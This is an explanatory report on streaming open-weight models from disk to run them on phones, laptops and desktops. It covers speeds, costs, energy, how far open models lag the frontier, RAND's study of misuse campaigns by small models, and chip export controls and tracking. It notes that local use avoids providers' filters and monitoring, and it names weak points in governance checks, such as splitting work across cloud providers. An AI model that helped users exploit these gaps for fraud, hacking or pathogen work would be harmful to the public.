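Phones have no fans, so they can slow well below their initial speed during a long answer. *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) found a larger drop during training, which is a heavier task than generating text. A plugged-in phone's speed fell from 166 tokens per second to between 83 and 89, mostly within minutes, and did not recover during the run. Every schedule that included pauses for cooling completed less work per hour than continuous training.

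At 0.6 tok/s, a 300-word answer from Qwen3.5-397B takes about 11 minutes on an iPhone, long enough that heat may slow the processor. If the phone spends most of that time waiting for storage, a slower processor may have little effect on generation speed. But slow generation keeps the phone drawing power for longer, and according to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026), slowing caused by heat can increase total battery drain.

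Laptops have more cooling but can still empty their batteries quickly. Tummalapalli and colleagues' laptop, with an RTX 4050 graphics card, held a steady 132 tok/s on battery power. It wrote almost 36,000 tokens in about five and a half minutes and used 12% of its charge, so a full charge would last about three quarters of an hour. If a streaming program drained the battery equally fast while writing 1 tok/s, a 300-word answer would use about 14% of the charge.

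### Drive wear

Streaming only reads the weights, so it wears the drive far less than writing the same amount of data would. A program that read 5 GB/s continuously would read 432 TB a day. Manufacturers typically rate a 1 TB consumer drive for about 600 TB of writes over its life, and writing at that rate would reach the limit in less than two days.

Very heavy reading can disturb the data in nearby cells, which the drive then has to rewrite. Giving the program too much memory can also cause writes, though this is easier to avoid. The operating system may start moving data out of memory, as in WARP's test with an oversized cache, and some of that data can end up on the drive.

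Installing a model also writes a lot of data, but only once. Downloading and converting Kimi K3 for WARP writes about 2.4 TB in total, less than half a per cent of that 600 TB rating.

### What the machines cost

The sharp rise in memory prices during 2026 has also made whole computers more expensive. Memory normally makes up about 15% of a laptop's parts cost, according to Windows Report's *Laptop prices could increase nearly 40% as memory and CPU costs spike* (2026), and the market research firm TrendForce expected the share to exceed 30%. EMSNow's *Rising Memory and CPU Prices Could Push Mainstream Notebook Prices Up* (2026) gives the firm's estimate that the price of a $900 laptop could rise by nearly 40%, to about $1,250, if manufacturers and shops kept their profit margins.

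These prices make streaming more attractive. A $1,999 MacBook Pro can store GLM-5.2 on its drive, while holding the whole 4-bit model in memory takes about four DGX Sparks, which cost nearly $19,000 before network equipment. Someone who already owns a PC with 32 GB of memory may need only a larger drive.

Drives are becoming more expensive too. Windows Report says Samsung and other suppliers planned further large increases in flash prices for the second quarter. It also says the head of Phison, which makes drive controllers, warned that memory and flash could be in short supply until 2030.

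## How close models on consumer devices come to the frontier

In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private. Models small enough for one consumer graphics card had been about a year behind in April. Streaming can reduce the lag on home computers by letting them run, slowly, the large open-weight models that don't fit on any consumer card.

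### The best open-weight model of any size

The three-month figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses an Artificial Analysis index that scores models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked up the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368.

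The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. An average over several months is therefore more informative than the lag on a single date. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026 on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed one unless the closed one was significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score higher raised the average to six months.

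Government evaluators, who use some unpublished tests, tend to find longer lags. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model scored about as well as closed models that were two months old. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. The table gives some of the scores behind that comparison, in per cent.

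| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| ExploitBench (attacking known flaws in a browser) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

All three models score close to the maximum on science questions, where GLM-5.2 appears equal to the other two. But it is far behind them on PortBench, a test that CAISI built and has not published. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

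The lag also varies with the type of task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 in Arena's text ranking. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models at hacking. In 41 attempts to exploit browser flaws, Kimi K3 was never able to run its own code on the target, while the best closed models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts and the best closed models in six or seven.

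The lag is shorter on simpler hacking tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, whereas open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind in 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for October 2026, measured on Epoch's own index of hacking ability, where GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

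#### Is the lag shrinking?

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) extended a trend on Artificial Analysis' main index and found that open models' lag behind the frontier would reach zero on that date. Raschka published on the same day as Dborin but measured a lag of 93 days on a different index. Dborin did not take the forecast seriously, because the average lag over 18 measures had stayed flat at just under five months. In coding, however, the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two.

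Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the lag of open-weight models moves in cycles, in which a closed developer makes an advance and others then work out how to copy it. By their count, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of agents. They conclude that the time halves with each era. But matching GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, took 6 months, so the halving depends on which model is chosen to mark the start of an era.

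Epoch AI's average lag rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Most of the evidence from 2026 fits a lag of three to eight months, with no clear trend.

### The best model on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI published the main study of this lag. It looked for the best models that would fit on a top consumer graphics card and checked when frontier models had reached the same scores. For the RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, the limit was about 40B parameters. At 4.5 bits per weight, a model of that size takes up 22.5 GB of the card's 32 GB, which leaves room for the KV cache.

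Epoch used four measures: GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Artificial Analysis' index and the ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Models running on one graphics card matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a July 2025 version of Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' index. OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 about eight months earlier, in December 2024. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer.

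Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its work up to late October 2026, includes no newer study of consumer hardware. But Epoch AI has published Capabilities Index scores up to August 2026, and applying Raschka's method to them gives a more recent estimate.

| Model | Total weights | Score | Release | First closed model to score as high | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31B | 142.4 | April 2026 | o1, December 2024 | 15.5 |
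| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35B | 145.0 | April 2026 | o3, April 2025 | 12.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 744B | 152.0 | June 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 7.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2,800B | 157.3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 |

Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B both fit on an RTX 5090 when quantized to 4 to 5 bits per weight. Epoch's margin of error puts the Qwen model's score between 142.1 and 148.1, which means a lag of 8 to 16 months. The 12-month figure is at the top of the range from 2025, but it is only weak evidence that the lag has grown, because the measures differ and the margin is wide. Newer small models, such as Qwen3.8-27B, are not included in the scores and may have shortened the lag.

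### What streaming changes

In April 2026, the best model that could run on one good graphics card was about 12 months behind the frontier on Epoch's index. Kimi K2.6, then the best open-weight model on that index, was 5 months behind. Streaming weights from disk lets home users who are willing to wait for slow output get close to that 5-month gap.

On the colibrì test desktop with the 24 GB graphics card, switching from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to GLM-5.2 raises the level of capability from that of o3 to that of Gemini 3 Pro. This is equal to seven months of progress at the frontier, but each token takes about 150 times as long to generate.

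Kimi K3 is even closer to the frontier, and WARP runs it at about half a token per second on a 64 GB laptop. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, so at 4.5 bits each it would take up about 620 GB and fit on the 1 TB drive of the cheapest MacBook Pro.

A streamed model can match its published score only if it has time to generate as many tokens as it did in the tests. CAISI allowed DeepSeek V4 Pro a weighted total of up to a million tokens per PortBench task. Generating even a tenth of that number at 0.5 tok/s would take more than two days.

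### What low-bit storage takes back

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 at 8 bits, while home users run it at 4 bits or fewer. CAISI's scoring method can roughly convert the lost quality into months of frontier progress. It turns success rates into points, and every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 in April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and performed about as well as GPT-5, from August 2025. The frontier therefore gained roughly 54 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

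In tests by Zhao and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 at 4.8 bits lost at most about 20 points on this scale, or less than two weeks of progress. DeepSeek-V3 at 2.9 bits lost about a month of progress on three of the four tests. On the fourth, competition maths, its odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 3.4, equivalent to about four months of progress. A good 4-bit file therefore loses very little of what streaming gains, but a poor file at under 3 bits could lose more than half of it on hard problems. Running fewer experts than the model was trained with, as Woods's Flash-MoE does, lowers performance further.

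### The objection from size

In April 2026, Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the next frontier models may be too large to run practically on consumer devices. Anthropic had recently announced Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that it offered to only a few partners, and some commentators feared that an open-weight equivalent would soon give everyone the same abilities.

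Lambert cited estimates of 3 to 5 trillion weights for the leading closed models, compared with about one trillion for the largest open-weight ones. Anthropic charged five times as much for Mythos as for Claude Opus, and Lambert guessed from this that Mythos was about twice as large and much less efficient to run. A model with 8 trillion weights would need about 100 H100s, a type of data-centre GPU, costing around $10,000 a day. Running a leading system was therefore "not something you can just do on a laptop". Lambert warned readers not to treat these estimates as fact.

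The figure of 100 GPUs is right for a model kept entirely in fast memory, since 8 trillion weights at 8 bits take up 8,000 GB and each H100 holds 80 GB. A streaming program needs far less fast memory. At 4.5 bits, the file would take up 4.5 TB and fit on the largest drive Apple sells in a MacBook Pro. If time per token grew in proportion to model size, WARP would slow from its speed with Kimi K3 to about 0.2 tok/s. The weights that every token uses would also take up more space, and would probably need a machine with well over 64 GB of memory.

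A 400-token answer would then take about half an hour. Lambert's argument holds for anyone who needs quick answers or wants to serve many users, but a very patient individual could still run such a model.

Moonshot AI also closed much of the gap in size within three months. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, close to the bottom of Lambert's range for closed models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes it as almost twice the size of DeepSeek V4 and the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4. But size is an unreliable guide to ability. Inkling has about a third more weights than GLM-5.2 but scores lower on Epoch's index, at 148.7 compared with 152.0.

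Kimi K3 was worse than Mythos at hacking. It scored 32% on ExploitBench in July, compared with 57% for the preview version of Mythos in CAISI's tests. Open-weight developers had caught up in model size faster than in hacking, the ability that worried people.

Lambert also pointed out that closed models come with tools and software, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, that a file of weights doesn't include. Cloutier and colleagues' experience supports this. They prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of its tools, even though Kimi K3 may score higher on their own tests.

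In April, Lambert expected the best open-weight models to fall further behind the frontier in overall ability. By December, the general indexes did not show the gap widening. In Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (August 2026), Lambert admitted to some "denial" about how Chinese developers kept up.

### What could widen or narrow the lag

Closed developers could lengthen the lag by training much larger models or by using them privately for longer before release. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before Anthropic released Claude Fable. Estimates of the lag based on release dates leave out this time.

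Developers of open-weight models could also stop publishing their best models. Alibaba published Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but offered the stronger Qwen 3.6 Plus only as a service. Plus scores 4.3 points higher on Epoch's index, which equals nearly four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year. Some American companies have instead moved toward publishing weights. Mozilla reports that a major US lab returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and Amazon published Ergo on 1 December.

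Home users could fall behind even if open-weight models keep pace with the frontier, because the best open-weight models are getting larger. WARP runs Kimi K3 at about a third of the speed that one developer reached with Kimi K2.5 on a machine with twice as much memory. Some of the difference comes from the machines, but Kimi K3 also uses more than three times as many weights per token as Kimi K2.5.

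Distillation works in the opposite direction, since developers can train their models on the answers of closed ones. It probably helps most with skills that closed models rarely refuse to use. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation is one reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. This may be because closed models refuse many requests to attack software, which leaves few good answers to learn from. A developer that relies on distillation also has to wait for a closed model to come out before copying it.

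Better small models would help people who do not want to stream weights. By Puri's estimate, the size a model needs for a given score fell about tenfold in a year. Epoch's index shows a similar change within one family of models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 145.0 in April 2026. Less than nine months earlier, a Qwen3 model with 235B weights had scored 144.8. The older model needs about 130 GB at 4.5 bits per weight, so most home users would have to stream it, while the newer one runs on a single graphics card. Small models would still have to gain more than 14 points a year to catch up with the frontier.

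## How much work a slow local model can do

At 1 tok/s, a computer generates 86,400 tokens a day. A million tokens would take 11.6 days, or 2.3 days at 5 tok/s. Whether a model is useful at home therefore depends on how many tokens the job needs and how long the user can wait.

### Tokens per task

In *ThermoQA* (2026), a thermodynamics test, Gemini and Grok 4 used fewer than 3,000 tokens per question, while Claude Opus used 12,000 to 53,000. Open-weight models also write a lot when they reason at full effort. In *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), Kimi K3 averaged 48,400 tokens per problem on 113 very hard maths problems, most of them unsolved.

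*FlowPlan* (Sepidband, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code wrote an average of 6,500 tokens per fault with Claude Sonnet 5, and 16,800 with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, when repairing faults in real software projects.

The table shows how long the writing alone would take.

| Task | Tokens written | 0.1 tok/s | 1 tok/s | 5 tok/s | 50 tok/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 400 | 1.1 hours | 6.7 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 8 seconds |
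| Technical question, brief reasoning | 3,000 | 8.3 hours | 50 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute |
| Software repair by an agent | 16,800 | 1.9 days | 4.7 hours | 56 minutes | 5.6 minutes |
| Hard maths problem, long reasoning | 48,400 | 5.6 days | 13.4 hours | 2.7 hours | 16 minutes |
| One million tokens | 1,000,000 | 116 days | 11.6 days | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |

Failed attempts usually take longer than successful ones. On the maths problems, GLM-5.1 wrote about 18,000 tokens when it was right and 62,000 when it was wrong, which would take 5 and 17 hours respectively at 1 token per second. Kimi K3 wrote 1.8 million tokens for each problem it solved, which would take three weeks at that speed.

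Agents have the same weakness. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that Kimi K2 used about two million more tokens on software faults that every model failed to fix than on those that every model fixed. The paper suggests that models cannot reliably recognise when a task is beyond them. Across four attempts at the same task, the highest token count was typically twice the lowest, so a home user can't predict the wait very well either.

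### Why an agent's token count exaggerates the wait

Claude Code with Haiku used 3.7 million tokens per fault, but 98% of them repeated the agent's earlier history, including every file it had opened. A program that keeps the KV cache does not have to process those tokens again. Without the cache, processing all 3.7 million at 1 tok/s would take 43 days.

Bai and colleagues' best-known figure is that agents use about 1,200 times as many tokens as a coding chat. Most of the difference comes from this repetition, so the figure is a poor guide to how much longer a local agent takes.

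Keeping the history does use memory. In one of Sepidband and colleagues' examples, the agent called the model 50 times and used 2.7 million tokens, an average of 54,000 per call. GLM-5.2's cache for 54,000 tokens takes up about 5 GB, which a laptop with 25 GB of memory would otherwise use for experts.

### Reading new text

An agent also has to read new text, which came to 28,000 tokens per fault with Sonnet and 64,000 with Haiku. At colibrì's measured speeds for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 37 tokens per second for reading and 1.5 for writing, an agent that used as many tokens as Haiku would spend half an hour reading and about three hours writing per fault. Without a saved cache, the reading would take 28 hours.

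Kimi K3 is far slower. At the 0.47 tok/s a user quoted for WASTE, it takes 38 hours to read 64,000 tokens, several times as long as it takes to write the answer. Even a short document can take hours. *BRQGen* (2026) describes a program that checks software bug reports for missing information. For each report, the program read about 10,500 tokens and wrote 725 using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Kimi K3 would need six hours to read that many tokens on the same laptop.

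Reading text in small pieces makes this worse for a streamed MoE model. An agent that reads 64,000 tokens over 50 calls takes in about 1,300 at a time, enough that GLM-5.2 has to load nearly all its experts from the drive on each call. At 5 GB/s, the 50 calls take about an hour.

Sepidband and colleagues' own method has the agent plan each repair on a diagram of the program. With Haiku, it more than halved total tokens, mostly by cutting repeated text. The agent wrote only about 13% less and read about 27% more new text. A home user would gain mainly from the drop in calls, from 50 to 17 in the example.

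Long prompts are slow even with all the weights in memory. Leitch (2026), in *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants*, ran several large models on a Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory. On prompts of 80,000 to 146,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 16 minutes per answer and got half the answers right. On shorter tasks, the best local model, Kimi K2.5, took 150 seconds per test, compared with 17 seconds for the best cloud model. When it chose tokens slightly more randomly, Kimi K2.5 sometimes reasoned for up to 250 minutes.

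### Matching the job to the speed

In the *Show HN* discussion of colibrì, one user wrote that 1 tok/s can be very useful for a project left running for six to eight hours, but that 0.05 to 0.1 tok/s "isn't really usable for much". Eight hours at 1 tok/s produces 28,800 tokens, enough to write one of the software repairs in the table. At 0.1 tok/s, the same eight hours produces 2,880 tokens, enough for one answer with brief reasoning. Another user suggested replacing the chat window with a queue of tickets for the model to work through.

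| Use | Speed needed | A large model streamed at about 1 tok/s |
|---|---|---|
| One good answer | Almost any | Minutes for a short answer, a night or more with long reasoning |
| Overnight job | About 1 tok/s | One software repair, or nearly 30 short reports if it reads quickly |
| Live conversation | About 5 tok/s and a quick start | Too slow |
| Thousands of parallel copies | Tens of thousands of tok/s in total | Out of reach |

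A conversation needs roughly 5 tok/s because people read about four words a second. Small models that fit in memory are easily fast enough for this, so many users will want one for chatting and a large model for the occasional hard question. A thousand copies of a model writing 50 tok/s each would produce as much text as 50,000 laptops writing 1 tok/s each.

### What it costs compared with the cloud

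*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) reports 2,700 runs of Kimi K3 on five software faults, using a rented cloud service. A run cost about 12 cents at the model's lowest reasoning setting and 56 cents at its highest.

Running the same model at home costs a similar amount in electricity alone. Sepidband and colleagues tested two Claude models on faults from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The models read 18,500 to 51,000 new tokens per fault and wrote 3,500 to 12,000. If Kimi K3 read and wrote as many tokens at about half a token per second, a laptop would need 13 to 37 hours per fault. At 50 watts and 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 8 to 24 cents.

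The laptop costs more than the electricity. A $2,000 machine that lasts four years costs $1.37 a day, or 74 cents to $2.11 for those hours. A laptop with enough memory for Kimi K3 costs more than $2,000. Someone who already owns the laptop and leaves it idle at night can reasonably ignore its cost.

Other open-weight models are even cheaper to rent. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports that 50 agent tasks cost $2 in total with GLM-5.3-Flash and $50 with Claude Opus 5. A desktop drawing 300 watts would have to finish each task within about an hour to use less than the 4 cents per task that GLM-5.3-Flash cost. One user in the Show HN thread pointed out that some cloud services offered GLM-5.2 for free.

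#### Energy per token

*Token Arena* (2026) estimates energy per token by dividing the power a machine draws by its speed, with corrections for how busy the machine is and for data-centre cooling. For a home computer, the simple version is enough:

joules per token = watts ÷ tokens per second

The power figures below are assumptions, and the costs again use 13 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Machine | Speed | Energy per token | Electricity per million tokens written |
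|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, 50 watts | 0.1 tok/s | 500 joules | $18 |
| Laptop, 50 watts | 1 tok/s | 50 joules | $1.80 |
| Laptop, 50 watts | 5 tok/s | 10 joules | $0.36 |
| Desktop with a graphics card, 400 watts | 50 tok/s | 8 joules | $0.29 |

*Position* (2026) gives 3 to 4 joules per token as typical for a model of about 65B weights on a server, though the figure varies widely. A laptop streaming at 1 token per second uses more than ten times as much energy per token, because it stays on while waiting for the drive and serves only one person.

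The gap is much smaller for models that fit in memory. *Intelligence per Watt* (2025) ran the same models on Apple's M4 Max and NVIDIA's B200, a data-centre GPU. The B200 achieved 1.6 to 2.3 times as much accuracy per joule.

Small local models can also be very cheap to run. *Enabling Cloud-Level Accuracy in Edge AI through IoT Data Preprocessing* (2026) found that a thousand short calls to phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model, used less than a tenth of a cent of electricity. The cheapest cloud model in the comparison cost 134 times as much. These figures leave out the price of the local computer and come from two different models, so they are weak evidence of which is cheaper overall. Asking phi4-mini to reason step by step raised its energy use about twentyfold.

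### Why people would still run it at home

A cloud provider can record every prompt, usually requires an account, and can refuse a request or close the account. None of this applies to a model running on the user's own machine. The model may still refuse a request because of its training, but no company sees the request. This makes local models useful to a doctor with confidential patient notes, and also to a criminal.

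Some people who want fewer restrictions use hosted models instead of running their own. *State of AI* (2026) analysed traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It found that roleplay made up about half of the open-weight models' tokens, and attributes this partly to those models' weaker content filters. All of this use was on hosted models. The paper notes that providers cannot see what people run on their own machines, so its figures don't measure how common local use is.

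Someone who rents GPUs and installs the weights on them avoids the model provider's filters but still has an account and a bill with the rental company. Interconnects estimated that bill at roughly $10,000 a day for a model with 8 trillion weights.

### Puri's study of small models and large campaigns

*Small models, big threats*, by Puri (2026) of the American policy research organisation RAND, examines how much harm people could do with models of fewer than 30B weights, which fit on consumer hardware without streaming. It compares models by size and score, estimates how much computing harmful campaigns would need, and compares that with how much ordinary business and research use.

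#### Smaller models with the same scores

Puri averaged the scores of more than 5,000 open-weight models on six tests of reasoning, knowledge, maths and following instructions, using data from a public Hugging Face leaderboard. For each date, Puri recorded the 25th-percentile size of the models above a given score. By this measure, the size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year. Meta's Llama models of different sizes also moved towards similar scores, around 45%.

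#### The simulated campaigns

Puri based four simulations on past cases: a network of automated accounts that posted about the Brexit referendum, an email fraud that cost a company over $46 million, an app that made fake nude images, and phone fraud with cloned voices. For each case, Puri measured the compute used by small text, image and speech models on an NVIDIA V100, an old data-centre GPU. Puri then simulated thousands of runs, varying the size of the model and the number and length of its outputs, and widened the resulting ranges tenfold in both directions.

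A single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra would have been enough for most of the estimates, and neither was under export controls. Ten V100s would have covered even the highest estimates, and Puri priced them at a few thousand dollars second-hand.

The text campaigns needed an average of only about 1 to 8 tok/s, based on Puri's assumption of 50,000 to 100,000 social media posts of 50 to 100 tokens each over 15 to 30 days. In colibrì's tests, a desktop with a 24 GB graphics card ran a 35B model at more than ten times the upper figure.

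#### The comparison with ordinary work

Puri argues that if governments lowered the limits on computing enough to block such campaigns, they would disrupt legitimate work, because each of five ordinary workloads needed more computing than any of the campaigns. The table gives Puri's estimates for the five workloads.

| Workload | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10 to 100 |
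| Checking a 1,000-person company's email for phishing for a day | 100 to 1,000 |
| Recognising objects for a self-driving car for four hours | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000 to 1 million |
| Training a system that recommends products or adverts | 1 million to 10 million |

Of the five, the claim clearly holds only for training the recommendation system, which needs more operations than the social media campaign. A model performs about two operations per weight for each token, so the campaign needs 10,000 to 600,000 trillion operations under Puri's assumptions. The call centre and the email filter need far fewer, and the estimates for the car and the proteins overlap with the campaign's range.

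A weaker version of Puri's argument still holds. Any limit low enough to stop the social media campaign would also stop a lot of scientific and commercial computing.

#### What the study leaves open

The campaigns are simulations that cover only the computing. The email fraud simulation, for example, assumes the attacker already controls accounts inside the company. Gaining that access may be much harder than writing the messages.

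Puri acknowledges that nobody has fully proved that models under 30B are good enough for these campaigns. Puri cites experiments in which a 7B model was as politically persuasive as many larger ones and people recognised fake faces and voices only about 60% of the time. But the evidence on phishing emails comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model.

The benchmarks are also old. The highest average score on the leaderboard was 52%, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. Newer small models are much stronger, so there is now less reason to doubt that they can write convincing text. The simulations cannot measure whether that text would change a vote or bring in money.

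### Risks that need volume and risks that need a good answer

Puri accepts that limits on computing would stop attackers from carrying out mass surveillance or running swarms of automated drones at scale, since more computing directly means more harm in those cases. But Puri argues that modest campaigns can also matter, and that someone designing a deadly pathogen might need very little computing.

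Disinformation and mass fraud need many messages, and voice fraud needs replies within a second or two. Small models that fit in memory can already produce both, so streaming a much larger model at 1 token per second adds little to these threats. Slow hardware does prevent one person from running thousands of copies of a near-frontier model.

Slow hardware protects much less against misuse that requires only a few expert answers. Someone who wants help with a pathogen can wait all night for a reply, and the danger depends on what the model knows and whether its answer is correct. Streaming matters most here because it lets a patient user run a stronger model than a graphics card can hold. As Puri points out, the person would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it.

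Slowness limits some kinds of hacking more than others. In the British and American government tests, Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. An attacker at home would probably need many attempts, each lasting days, and the company might notice the intrusion in the meantime. Searching a downloaded program for flaws doesn't involve that time pressure, so a model that needs a week to find one could still be dangerous.

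## Can hardware controls contain a published model?

The hardware controls in force in late 2026 cover data-centre chips, large cloud customers and very large training runs. None of them stops someone from running a downloaded model on an ordinary computer, and extending them to prevent this would mean restricting almost every computer on sale. They still give governments some power over who trains new models and who can run existing ones for millions of people.

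### Export thresholds

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. It first restricted AI chips in October 2022, and its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified the criteria.

The main criterion is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with:

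TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An NVIDIA H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. TPP excludes the extra speed a chip gains by skipping zeros.

BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy for China in January. BIS now considers applications case by case, instead of normally refusing them, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, such as NVIDIA's H200. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an American laboratory must first test the chips' performance.

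In November, BIS targeted companies that rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Its stated aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP in total to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. That is the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

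### Gaming cards, laptops and phones

A chip sold for ordinary computers falls under the export controls only if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded that limit, so the company made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090D. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* places the RTX 4090D below the limit.

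The table applies the formula to the manufacturers' own speed ratings.

| Chip | TPP | Above 4,800? |
|---|---|---|
| H100, for data centres | 15,800 | Yes |
| RTX 5090, desktop card | 6,700 | Yes |
| RTX 5090, laptop version | 3,600 | No |
| DGX Spark | 2,000 | No |
| AI processor in the iPhone 16 Pro | 280 | No |

Only the fastest desktop cards exceed the limit, and the rule restricts only where sellers may send them. Anyone in the United States can buy an RTX 5090 and run any model on it.

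*Micro Center requires photo ID and signed no-export pledge* (Morales, 2026) reports that the retailer made a buyer of an RTX 5090 show identification, state where the card would be installed and promise to keep it in the country. The buyer did not have to promise anything about which models the card would run. TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026) notes that these requirements follow federal guidance on preventing smuggling, although no federal rule appears to require the declaration.

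### Tracking chips and checking customers

A chip registry would record who holds each advanced chip from manufacture to disposal. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of using hardware to govern AI and judges that a registry needs engineering work but no new research.

Location checks would help find smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers 300 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

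The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require checks of this general kind on exported AI chips. Under the version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department could choose between methods such as location signals and periodic inspections, and would have up to a year to impose a requirement. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking rules "potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), NVIDIA representatives privately told one of the bill's sponsors that the company could do the tracking. In November, Congress was still negotiating whether to include the bill in its annual defence act.

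Cloud providers can also check who their customers are, as banks do. An American executive order of 2023 required such checks for foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The January 2026 export rule brought back a narrower version, under which Chinese buyers of H200-class chips must screen the chips' remote users. A customer can get around checks by splitting the work among several providers, so that each sees only a small job.

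### Limits built into chips

Engineers have proposed building limits into the chips. In a design by Petrie, thousands of small circuits spread across a chip each control part of its logic. Each circuit has an allowance that falls as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the circuit stops its part of the chip unless an authority has sent a new coded licence. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would take up about half a per cent of an H100.

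A second proposal puts a separate processor in a sealed case, where it monitors everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. A third would reuse the H100's existing activity counters. Ansari considers this the cheapest option and the easiest to defeat, because manufacturers added the counters to find faults, and software can access them.

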